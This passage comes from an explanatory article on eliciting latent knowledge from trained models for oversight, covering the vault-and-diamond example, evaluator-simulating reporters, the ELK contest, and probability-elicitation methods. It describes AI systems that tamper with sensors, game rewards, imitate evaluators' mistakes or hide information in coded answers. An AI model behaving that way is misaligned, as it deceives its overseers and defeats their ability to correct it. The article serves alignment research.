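# Eliciting latent beliefs and goals from trained models for oversight

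## What an overseer needs to learn from a trained model

Eliciting latent beliefs and goals is the AI safety problem of finding out what a trained model estimates, assumes and aims at when its ordinary output does not show it. The problem arises because developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing its beliefs and goals themselves, and training favours whatever internal mechanisms perform well. The overseer is the person, team or system that judges the model's behaviour and supplies its training signal, which is the labels, demonstrations, preferences or rewards used to change the model. Elicitation is any procedure that recovers the model's beliefs or goals in a form the overseer can use.

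The standard example, from the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out whichever one leads to footage that people would judge good. Most of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Suppose that one of them lets a thief leave with the diamond after tampering with the camera, which goes on showing a diamond on its pedestal. The human evaluator approves the footage, and the search picks that sequence. The predictor could hardly have forecast this footage correctly without working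 out, somewhere in its calculation, that the camera would stop showing the room, but the overseer sees only the footage.

A neural network turns an input into an output in many steps, and the vectors of numbers it computes along the way are its activations. If the predictor represents the tampering at all, it does so in its activations. An obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The developers could attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and fine-tune it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But the reporter may learn to say what a human evaluator would conclude from the video. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training on behavioural feedback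 alone can rule this out with certainty.

### Honest answers and true answers

The theft is a latent variable, a fact that the overseer cannot observe directly when asking about it. Whether a fact is latent depends on who is asking. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. A model may be able to observe a fact that is latent for the overseer because it has access to data the overseer lacks. It may also have the same data and infer more from it. For example, a drone and its operator can both receive the raw readings of a laser scanner, but only the drone can work out the shape of the building ahead from them.

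For facts of this kind, the overseer has to rely on the model's answers. An answer can be good because it is truthful (it matches the world) or because it is honest (it matches the model's own belief). In Friedl and colleagues' definitions, if Y is the fact in question and o is what the model observes, an answer y is truthful if Y = y, and honest if the model's own probabilities satisfy Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′. An honest answer is thus the model's best guess, and it is the same whether the model is 51% or 99% sure.

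A football example illustrates the difference between honesty and accuracy. A referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and on the one occasion when they are wrong, he repeats their mistake. His call is honest but false. Another referee wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes, so he ignores a correct report and disallows a good goal. He is honest too, and he had the information he needed, but his false belief about the linesmen led him to the wrong call. An overseer who could look up the right call afterwards would mark both decisions as wrong but learn nothing about whether the referees were honest.

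### Estimates, priors and goals

An overseer may want more than a model's honest best guess. For example, a language model that decides whether patients should be tested for chronic kidney disease estimates the probability that each patient has the disease, given their chart. This estimate is a latent belief if the model uses it, whether or not it states it. The estimate depends on a prior, which is the probability the model would assign before seeing the chart. The model also has a goal, which is whatever its choices tend to bring about across situations. Researchers often represent a goal by a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the model's choices look like attempts to maximize the expected number.

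To see how the three combine, suppose, with invented figures, that the prior is 10% and the chart is three times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. The odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, so the estimate is 25%. Whether to order the test then depends on the goal. If a missed case counts as r times as bad as a needless test, testing is the better choice whenever the estimate exceeds 1/(r + 1). The patient therefore gets the test if r = 9, where the threshold is 10%, but not if r = 2, where it is 33%.

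When this model sends a patient home, an overseer can't tell why from the decision alone. The model may have started with too low a prior probability of illness, misread the chart, or put a lot of weight on avoiding needless tests, and each of these would need a different correction.

### What it means for a model to believe or want something

Eliciting a model's beliefs and goals assumes that it has them. One way to test this is to check whether attributing a belief to the model helps predict what it will do next. Smolin and Wilder (2026) built such a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using 500 cases each from kidney screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 separate prompts per case. One asked for a probability, two for coarser ratings, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision, sometimes with stated costs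 or betting odds.

They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. For the decisions they assumed

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The values of α and β belong to the prompt and z belongs to the case. The restriction on β matters, because it means that a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. Without some restriction of this sort a single number could encode any behaviour whatever, and calling it a belief would mean nothing. On new cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

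They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC, the usual measure for detectors in this field, to answers with more than two possible values. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, a version fitted on two of the areas also predicted decisions in the third, with AUROCs close to 1. This last result is the most persuasive, because there is no particular reason to expect a curve fitted to one kind of question to work on another.

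In this operational sense, a model "believes" that a patient is probably ill if a single number for that patient explains both its statements and its decisions about her. The evidence covers only one-off decisions about a single yes-or-no fact, which are a small part of what people use language models for. It also shows that the model's answers are coherent, but not that they are sincere, because a single z would fit equally well if the model had answered all sixteen prompts as it expected its evaluator to answer them.

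An overseer who recovers a belief from one conversation learns something about that conversation as well as about the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the other half was variation among answers that followed the same reasoning.

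"Wants" can have the same kind of meaning. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) roughly defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to a simulated character run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character consults its goals when it decides whether a new event deserves attention. An interpretationist would say that the character wants to hold the party if supposing so explains what it does across many situations. The goals that worry overseers are harder to identify because nobody wrote them into a description. A coding assistant whose programs always pass the tests might be aiming to write working programs or only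 to pass the tests, and no one can tell which until it meets a bad test.

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic can accept all of these predictions and still deny that anything definite inside the network corresponds to the word "belief". Christiano and colleagues expect real models to reason messily, using rules of thumb and perhaps different methods for different situations. If so, there may be no single place in the network that represents "the diamond is gone". By contrast, Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that internal representations drive part of what language models do. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying in language models, relies on similar evidence. It cites a network trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal representation of the board, and it reports that larger models more often pass checks for consistency across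 related questions.

An Othello board is an easy case, though, since people already know what a representation of it should contain. A vault predictor might track what occupies each point in space and have nothing that corresponds to "stolen". Someone would then have to map the model's picture of the world to a human one, which *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies as the core difficulty. The sceptic's doubt matters more for finding a belief in the activations, which requires the belief to be there, than for predicting behaviour, which requires only that the model's answers be coherent.

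### Why the training signal depends on it

The overseer's ignorance matters more because it also changes what the model learns. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the vault report, called the remedy informed oversight, meaning that an overseer should be able to find out everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is.

The vault example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the overseer gives a reward of 1 if the final footage shows the diamond and 0 if it does not. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that a plan that guards the diamond succeeds 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.90. A plan that tampers with the camera loses the diamond every time but produces the right footage 99% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.99. Training or search on this reward favours the tampering plan because its expected reward is higher, even if the model has no malice.

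An article on the explanatory site Arbital, *Informed oversight*, states the condition more formally. Let U(y) be the real value of an output y and B(y) the reward the overseer gives it. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the model, meaning that the model has no information that would let it predict where the two differ, then maximising the reward amounts, from the model's perspective, to maximising real value. This is hard to achieve even for an overseer who is smarter than the model. Christiano's example is a model that is asked to produce original work and copies instead. The overseer might have to search every book in existence to find the source, which the model already has.

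An overseer could refuse to reward anything it does not understand. That would be safer, but it would mean giving up actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. More cameras would also help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors, but they do not rely on them because the extra cameras may stop working against a system that makes sufficiently sophisticated plans. The researchers also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would rather extract the information the predictor already has.

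So far the overseer has been mistaken about the world, because it does not know what the model's action did. An overseer can also be mistaken about the system, meaning what the model already assumes or is pursuing, even with a perfect view of the vault. In the kidney example, a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, so the threshold for testing is 10%. The overseer thinks the model's prior is 10%, shows it the chart, and expects it to estimate 25% and order a test. But the model's prior is 2%, so the same chart raises its estimate only to about 6%, and it sends the patient home. The overseer knows that the patient is ill, but it may conclude that the model cannot read charts or does not care about missed cases, and then try to correct a fault the model doesn't have.

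Mistakes about a model's goals can go unnoticed for longer. Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as when a model performs well on the training objective during training but, under new conditions, competently pursues a different objective and performs very badly on the original one. Until conditions change, an overseer who is wrong about the model's goal still sees the behaviour they expect.

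### The order of work

The easiest approach is to ask the model for its estimates and priors. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives one reason not to rely on this alone: people often write false things, so for a model trained to continue human text, the most likely answer is not always the true one. The overseer can next try to read beliefs from the model's activations. The basic tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property such as "this statement is true". A newer approach uses a second language model to describe the activations in words. The overseer can also train the model to report accurately on its own behaviour. Goals need separate treatment because the overseer has to infer them largely from the model's choices across many situations.

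The results of elicitation need checking, but nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model believes. Researchers therefore test elicitation methods on model organisms, models with a known belief, secret or goal that the researchers planted deliberately. An overseer who understands a model reasonably well can then teach it from its actual starting point, which is 2% in the kidney case, and correct any part of the training signal that was based on a misunderstanding of the model.

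## Why rewarding correct answers does not guarantee honest ones

The reporter in the vault example looks easy to train. The developers first let a weak AI system run the vault, using plans that people can follow from the footage and the list of actions. The weak system sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching can tell. People label every case, and the developers fine-tune the reporter on these labels. Then they put the stronger system in charge and ask the reporter about plans that nobody can follow.

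*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the same procedure outside the vault example, for an AI system that makes money for its owner. The owner would also like to ask it why Alice just wired $1,000 into the bank account. The owner trains it on questions that people can answer reliably and hopes that it will answer the rest just as honestly.

### Two reporters with the same score

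Christiano and colleagues make the problem precise in a simple case, where they assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, each pointing from one variable to another that depends on it. Some variables may be coarse, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others very fine, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor takes the footage so far and the proposed actions as given, computes probabilities for all the other variables, and uses them to predict the footage to come. The people who label the training cases have their own Bayes net, with different variables.

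The reporter can answer by direct translation, converting what the predictor has computed into human terms. The predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A direct translator finds the points the diamond occupies and reports which of these values they correspond to.

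The reporter can also use evaluator simulation, in which it takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and computes what a person who had seen both would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter the human simulator. The term "evaluator simulation" also covers evaluators that are not human.

Suppose people can check 1,000 cases and label them all correctly. Both reporters score 1,000 out of 1,000, because a person's conclusion matches what happened in every case. Now take 50 cases in which the stronger system has lost the diamond and faked the footage well enough to fool the evaluator, and assume the predictor has correctly inferred what happened in all 50. The direct translator answers "no" all 50 times when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the evaluator simulator answers "yes" all 50 times. An overseer who kept grading would give the simulator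 50 out of 50 and the translator 0, so further training would remove whatever honesty the reporter had.

Even on checkable cases, direct translation and evaluator simulation score the same only if the labels are perfect. If the labellers get 10 of the 1,000 cases wrong and the reporter can learn to predict those mistakes, direct translation scores 990 and evaluator simulation still scores 1,000.

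Friedl and colleagues give an example closer to current practice, in which developers use an engineer's labels to train a model to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's label. Models that learned these two things would give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

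### Proposed fixes and the cases that break them

Christiano and colleagues test possible remedies in a kind of game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world in which the strategy produces a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer even though the model contains the correct information. The world can be unlikely as long as it is consistent. They use this harsh standard because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, when there may be little time to find another.

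An early proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observer, and then labels whether the diamond is safe. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

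The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer, who patiently checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels throughout training. But if the stronger system later exploits some property of transistors that no person understands, even the patient observer would miss it, and so would the reporter. AI assistants could help people understand more, but the reporter could simulate a person with that help too. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that such help could always keep up with the stronger system using a reasonable amount of resources. For instance, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain why a given protein folds as it does.

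If better data can't separate the two reporters, the developers could penalise complexity or computing time so that training favours the translator over the reporter that simulates a person. Simulating a person seems to take more work, since the reporter needs a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed.

The penalty for simulating a person stays roughly fixed, while the penalty for translation can grow with the predictor. Suppose, in invented units, that the penalty for simulation is always 100. The penalty for translation might be 20 when the predictor represents the world as solid objects and 500 when it represents the world as atoms, because the reporter then has to identify a diamond from its atoms. With the larger predictor, the simulator gets the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues think this defeats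 penalties on complexity, but they are less sure about penalties on computing time, because a translator may be able to reuse the predictor's work and some training questions may be hard enough to make simulation slow.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which came from a public contest for solutions (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge). The footage can be identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. An evaluator simulator must give the same answer in both situations, because it bases its answers on the footage, but a direct translator gives different answers. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example by measuring how much the answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

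But a reporter can vary its answers without reporting anything. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think it 90% likely that the diamond is safe and 10% likely that it is gone. The reporter can pick one of these possibilities at random and describe it, using the predictor's internal state the way a program uses a random seed, an arbitrary number that starts a sequence of random choices. The internal state differs between the two situations, so the answers can differ too. The reporter then collects the reward for variety, though its answers have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

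The natural fix is to reward only useful variation. The largest family of winning entries did this by training another AI system to perform some task using the reporter's answers, usually guessing the predictor's activations. The reporter was rewarded when its answers helped. This fails if the reporter can use its answers as a code, for instance by hiding information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can block simple codes by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center could still imagine codes that would survive these measures, but acknowledged that this required an additional pessimistic assumption about the world.

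Some entrants proposed training the reporter on the judgments of a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. If the developers don't label which judgments came from which evaluator, the reporter may learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than all of those in training but can still be fooled. They can avoid this by labeling each judgment with its evaluator's position in the series, so that the reporter must learn how judgments change as evaluators improve. But the reporter may learn a model of how its training data was produced. Because that process could not have produced a perfect evaluator's judgment, the reporter may then respond badly when asked for one.

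*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revives this idea for language models. The method trains a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it each time which standard applies. When the model is deployed, it is asked to meet the standard of an "ideal" evaluator. This closely resembles the tagged version, so the same objection applies. But the objection shows only that the method could fail, and it would take experiments to find out whether it does with real language models.

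### What the contest settled

The contest ran in January and February 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample already published, even if it did not solve the problem. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that was new to the organisers and either looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea.

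The organisers received 197 proposals. They awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the top prize. Several entries contained ideas that were new to the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The organisers found a counterexample to every main family of proposals.

That is reasonable evidence that the problem has no easy solution that capable people could find within a couple of months, but not that it has no solution at all. Before the contest, Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem is solvable at perhaps 50%, and the broken proposals are compatible with either outcome. The contest also provided little evidence about real models, since the organisers themselves wrote that the failures they describe "may or may not come up in practice". They suspected that better data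 alone would never be enough, and that a solution would probably have to take account of the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues later formalized this suspicion using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node represents an agent's choice, and a utility node scores the outcome. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the variable is observable, so the agent knows its value when it chooses. All other variables are latent.

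The main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), and it chooses an answer. The developers see the same report. Nobody measures sunshine, so it is latent for both the system and the developers. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to all three measurements because sunshine affects them, so the system can make an informed guess about it. But there is no arrow from sunshine to the utility node, because the developers cannot base a reward on something they do not observe.

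Suppose the system earns 1 for stating a measurement correctly and 0 otherwise. Sunshine is not measured, so honest and dishonest answers about it both earn 0. The developers could instead grade these answers by their own best guess. Suppose they assume that every dry day is sunny, but the system has learned that dry, cold, windless days are overcast 70% of the time (the rule and the figure are invented). On such a day, the honest answer is "no sunshine", but the developers reward "sunshine".

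Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this one during training, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluator simulator, which they call an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the answers with the highest expected utility under every change in the environment's probabilities. For example, the station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, might jam and make every report show no wind. If the reward depends on the actual wind, as measured at a different station, a robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

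A training strategy consists of an objective that depends only on what the developers can observe, a way of collecting data, and a learning algorithm. Solving ELK means finding a training strategy that produces a model that can answer questions about its environment, is robustly capable at the task it was originally trained for, and gives its honest best guess about every variable, including those latent for the developers.

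### When correct feedback does favour honesty

The same framework shows why rewarding correct answers is sensible to begin with. Suppose the developers buy a perfect sunshine recorder and reward the system whenever its answer agrees with it. On the dry, cold, windless day, "no sunshine" earns 0.7 on average and "sunshine" earns 0.3, so the system does best by giving its honest best guess, even though that guess is wrong three times in ten.

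Random errors in the feedback don't necessarily change which answer is better. If the recorder gives the wrong reading at random 10% of the time, "no sunshine" matches its reading with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so it is still the better answer. Systematic errors are the harmful ones, because a capable system can learn to reproduce them.

Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result. Suppose the agent's observations always settle the question, so that a correct model of the environment would give one answer a probability of 1. Then, in almost all environments of the kind they consider, an agent above some level of capability always has a correct best guess. For such an agent, honest answers and truthful answers are the same. This result does not apply to the weather reporter, because three measurements are not enough to settle whether the sun is shining.

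The result also assumes that the agent's answer has no effect on anything else the reward depends on. This assumption is reasonable for a weather report, but less so for a reporter whose answer determines whether the vault carries out a plan.

### The impossibility theorem and its reach

All of this concerns situations in which the feedback is correct, and the overseer wants honest answers in other situations too. The impossibility theorem is about the step from one to the other. Suppose that

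- the training objective rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make some on at least one other distribution; and
- the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

Then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove this, suppose the developers ask about sunshine only on rainy days and on warm dry ones, and their rule always gives the right answer on those days. An objective that rewards the most probable answer then has exactly the same optimal policies on the training days as one that rewards whatever the evaluator would say. An agent that tries to agree with the evaluator everywhere is therefore optimal in training, and a strategy that does not distinguish between optimal agents may return it. On the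 first cold, dry, windless day after training, this agent answers "sunshine".

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the learning algorithm may output either. Under this definition, the theorem's conclusion is close to its premise, since developers who have no grounds for ruling out the simulator cannot be certain that they won't get it. I think the theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution must give some reason why training would produce the honest agent rather than a simulator that does equally well. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered were attempts to supply such a reason.

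The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. "May produce" would still apply to a strategy that yielded an honest agent 999 times in 1,000. Ordinary training also favours some of the policies that fit the data over others. If developers could show that it reliably favours direct translation, their strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply to it.

Methods that use the model's internals can also avoid this problem. Two agents that give identical answers in training may compute them differently, and a method that examines their activations, such as probing, might tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, but they do not offer a solution.

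The theorem assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. This makes the result stronger in one respect, because the ambiguity between honesty and simulation remains even without the mismatched variables that Christiano and colleagues built their counterexamples around.

### Why honesty may generalise anyway

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* reports that many researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect to find a way to get sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly instead of learning to game the training objective. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and the most natural way to answer a question about it may be to put that understanding into words. Imitating a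 human evaluator's mistakes seems less direct. If training tends to find the simpler policy, and honesty is simpler for real models, the overseer may get honest answers without special precautions.

Other optimists accept that honesty might fail to generalise in a superintelligent system. They hope that developers can manage with weaker systems, whose work people can break into parts they understand, and use those systems to help find a better solution.

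Some experiments support the first hope. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on topics outside that set. They suggest that language models train on text from both reliable and unreliable sources, and that the reliable ones share recognisable features. A model can therefore learn to write like a reliable source in general, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to make it do so.

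Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared ways of making models honest in a range of settings where the models state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on generic examples that discourage deception were among the best techniques. The success of generic examples is encouraging because an overseer will rarely know in advance what a model will lie about.

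Neither result settles the matter, because the researchers had to know the truth or the model's belief themselves to count an answer as truthful or a statement as a lie. A model that had learned to say what well-informed researchers would accept could also have improved on these tests. The experiments make it less likely that models learn honesty only topic by topic, but they provide little evidence about the 50 cases in which the evaluator is wrong.

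*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that language models can behave in ways that look dishonest without acquiring the coherent motive that a dishonest person would have. That would make scheming less of a concern, but a model can simulate its evaluator without any motive to deceive. It would just be answering a slightly different question from the one the overseer meant to ask.

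*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* calls for direct tests of whether models trained to be honest where people can check their answers remain honest where people cannot. Such a test can tell the two policies apart only in cases where the researchers know the truth but the evaluator who supplied the training labels would get it wrong. In the weather example, the researchers would keep a sunshine recorder's readings from the developers and compare the system's answers with those readings on cold, dry, windless days.

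## Asking a model for its estimates and priors

Asking a model takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to start there, even though the model may answer as its evaluator would. In practice, an overseer first meets a more basic difficulty, which is that different ways of asking for a probability often give different numbers.

### Three ways to get a probability

In the kidney example, an overseer could ask for the chance that the patient is ill and get the answer "70%". They could also ask for a yes or a no and look at the probability of each answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 90%. Or the overseer could ask the yes-or-no question 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count the answers. Sixteen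 yeses would give an estimate of 80%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts existing methods into the same three families: verbalized, probability-based and consistency-based confidence.

These invented figures differ because the methods measure different things. A token probability is the chance that the model writes particular words. A model that is confident the patient is well may divide its probability between "healthy", "no disease" and "no sign of illness", leaving each with a low probability. Repeated sampling can count all three as one answer, but it requires twenty answers instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Sampling does capture the variation that Smolin and Wilder found between reasoning attempts, which token probabilities can miss. Once a model has reasoned to "yes", the token probability of "yes" may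 be close to 1, even if another attempt would have ended in "no".

Stated confidence tends to be too high, at least in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that, on the same questions, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the average token probability and 60 to 78 points above the share of correct answers.

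But an answer's token probability also depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models and four sets of questions, changing only that text and keeping each model's answer and stated confidence fixed. The answers' average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers changed too. As a detector of correct answers, token probability had an AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Whether token probability or stated confidence looks better can therefore depend on the preceding text, which some earlier studies did not report.

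Most of this shift came from the instructions in the prompt, probably because a chat model given a bare question tends to begin with a full sentence, which makes any short answer improbable, right or wrong. When a model is scoring its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the answer's token probability under the same prompt that produced it.

The overseer can also combine the two methods. Suppose a model is asked for a probability and has written "0." so far. The next digit is 9 with probability 0.5 and 6 with probability 0.5. The overseer will see only one of them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead reads the probabilities of all ten digits and averages them:

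c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05),

where d runs from 0 to 9 and the 0.05 places each value in the middle of its range. Here c = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) does something similar with two-digit numbers. The finer scale helps when someone has to choose a cut-off. To be at least 98% accurate on the cases they kept, users had to reject 28.1% of cases, compared with 39.7% using a coarser score.

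*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five methods of estimating confidence in models trained to describe another model's activations. The task was to name a secret word. In one pair of examples, the model stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement across twenty samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Stated confidence was useless on all four models tested. When the 20 possible words were known in advance, scoring each one directly worked best. This also raised accuracy, because generic words such as "secret" no longer took probability away from the real answer.

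Most of these studies test whether a stated number predicts correct answers, not whether it matches what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder come closer to testing the match with belief, because they compare models' statements with their decisions. The most capable models they tested did well, so the poor results for stated numbers in small models may not hold for the strongest ones.

### Scoring a report against the outcome

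If the overseer will eventually learn what happened, they can score the reports in a way that makes the honest one the best. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true chance is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected loss is lowest when p = q. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For a patient with a 25% chance of illness, the expected loss is 0.1875 for a report of 25%, 0.2275 for a report of 5%, and 0.25 for a report of 50%.

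Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the overseer used the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of its square. If the model's estimate is q and it reports p, the expected loss would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is 0.25 + 0.5p when q = 0.25. The best report would be 0%, and a model trained on this rule would learn to round its estimates to 0% or 100%.

The Brier score is also useful for comparing models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested a fine-tuning method for calibration and read the model's confidence from its digit probabilities. On questions unlike those in the training data, the score (multiplied by 100) fell from 31.2 to 22.8. Answering 50% to every question would score 25, so the model's confidence before fine-tuning was worse than no information.

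Proper scoring rules need an outcome to score against. A biopsy can settle whether the patient was ill, but nobody checks the vault after a successful theft. If the overseer uses a person's verdict in place of the outcome, q becomes the chance that the person says yes, and the scoring rule rewards evaluator simulation just as it would otherwise reward honesty. For the tampering plan, the model would minimize its expected loss by reporting a 99% chance that the diamond is safe.

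### Checking answers against each other

An overseer can check whether a model's answers are consistent even without knowing the outcome. The simplest check is to ask about an event and its negation in separate conversations, since a model given both questions together can subtract its first answer from 100%. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the patient has kidney disease and, in a new conversation, a 55% chance that she does not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 85%. If both come from a single estimate, at least one of them differs from it by at least 7.5 points, though the check doesn't show which.

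Another check is to reword the answer being rated. Kim and Kang used a trivia dataset that lists several accepted forms of each answer. They gave models two correct forms of the same answer and asked how likely each was to be right. Confidence was 11 points higher on average for the dataset's standard form, which the models also used more often themselves. By comparison, across all the datasets, models rated a correct answer less than 6 points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question, so familiar wording seems to have mattered at least as much as being right.

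Failing these checks is more informative than passing them. When *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reworded its request for a confidence level, every model remained overconfident. Four of the five moved by less than 10 points, so their answers were fairly stable but still far too high. A model that simulates its evaluator can also pass, as long as the evaluator is coherent.

### Recovering a prior from a chain of guesses

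Priors are harder to elicit by asking. If an overseer asks what share of patients have kidney disease, the model might repeat a published figure but rely on a different one when it reads a chart. *AutoElicit* (2024) tests for this gap by inferring the prior that a model's predictions imply and comparing it with the prior the model stated.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, inferred a model's prior from repeated predictions instead of asking for it directly. They adapted a method that psychologists use on people. In one experiment, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again with that age. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds each. Because each new age depends only on the previous prediction,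 the influence of the starting age fades and the predictions come to reflect GPT-4's prior.

A case with two hypotheses shows why this works. Suppose a coin is of type A or type B, and the model's prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Type A lands heads 90% of the time and type B 30%. In each round, the model sees one flip and guesses the coin's type. The researchers then flip a coin of the guessed type, and the model sees that flip in the next round.

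By Bayes' rule, the probability of A after heads is 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.923. After tails it is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.364. Assume that the model samples from its posterior, meaning that it guesses A with exactly these probabilities. Then the chance that the next guess is A is

- 0.9 × 0.923 + 0.1 × 0.364 = 0.867 if the current guess is A;
- 0.3 × 0.923 + 0.7 × 0.364 = 0.531 if the current guess is B.

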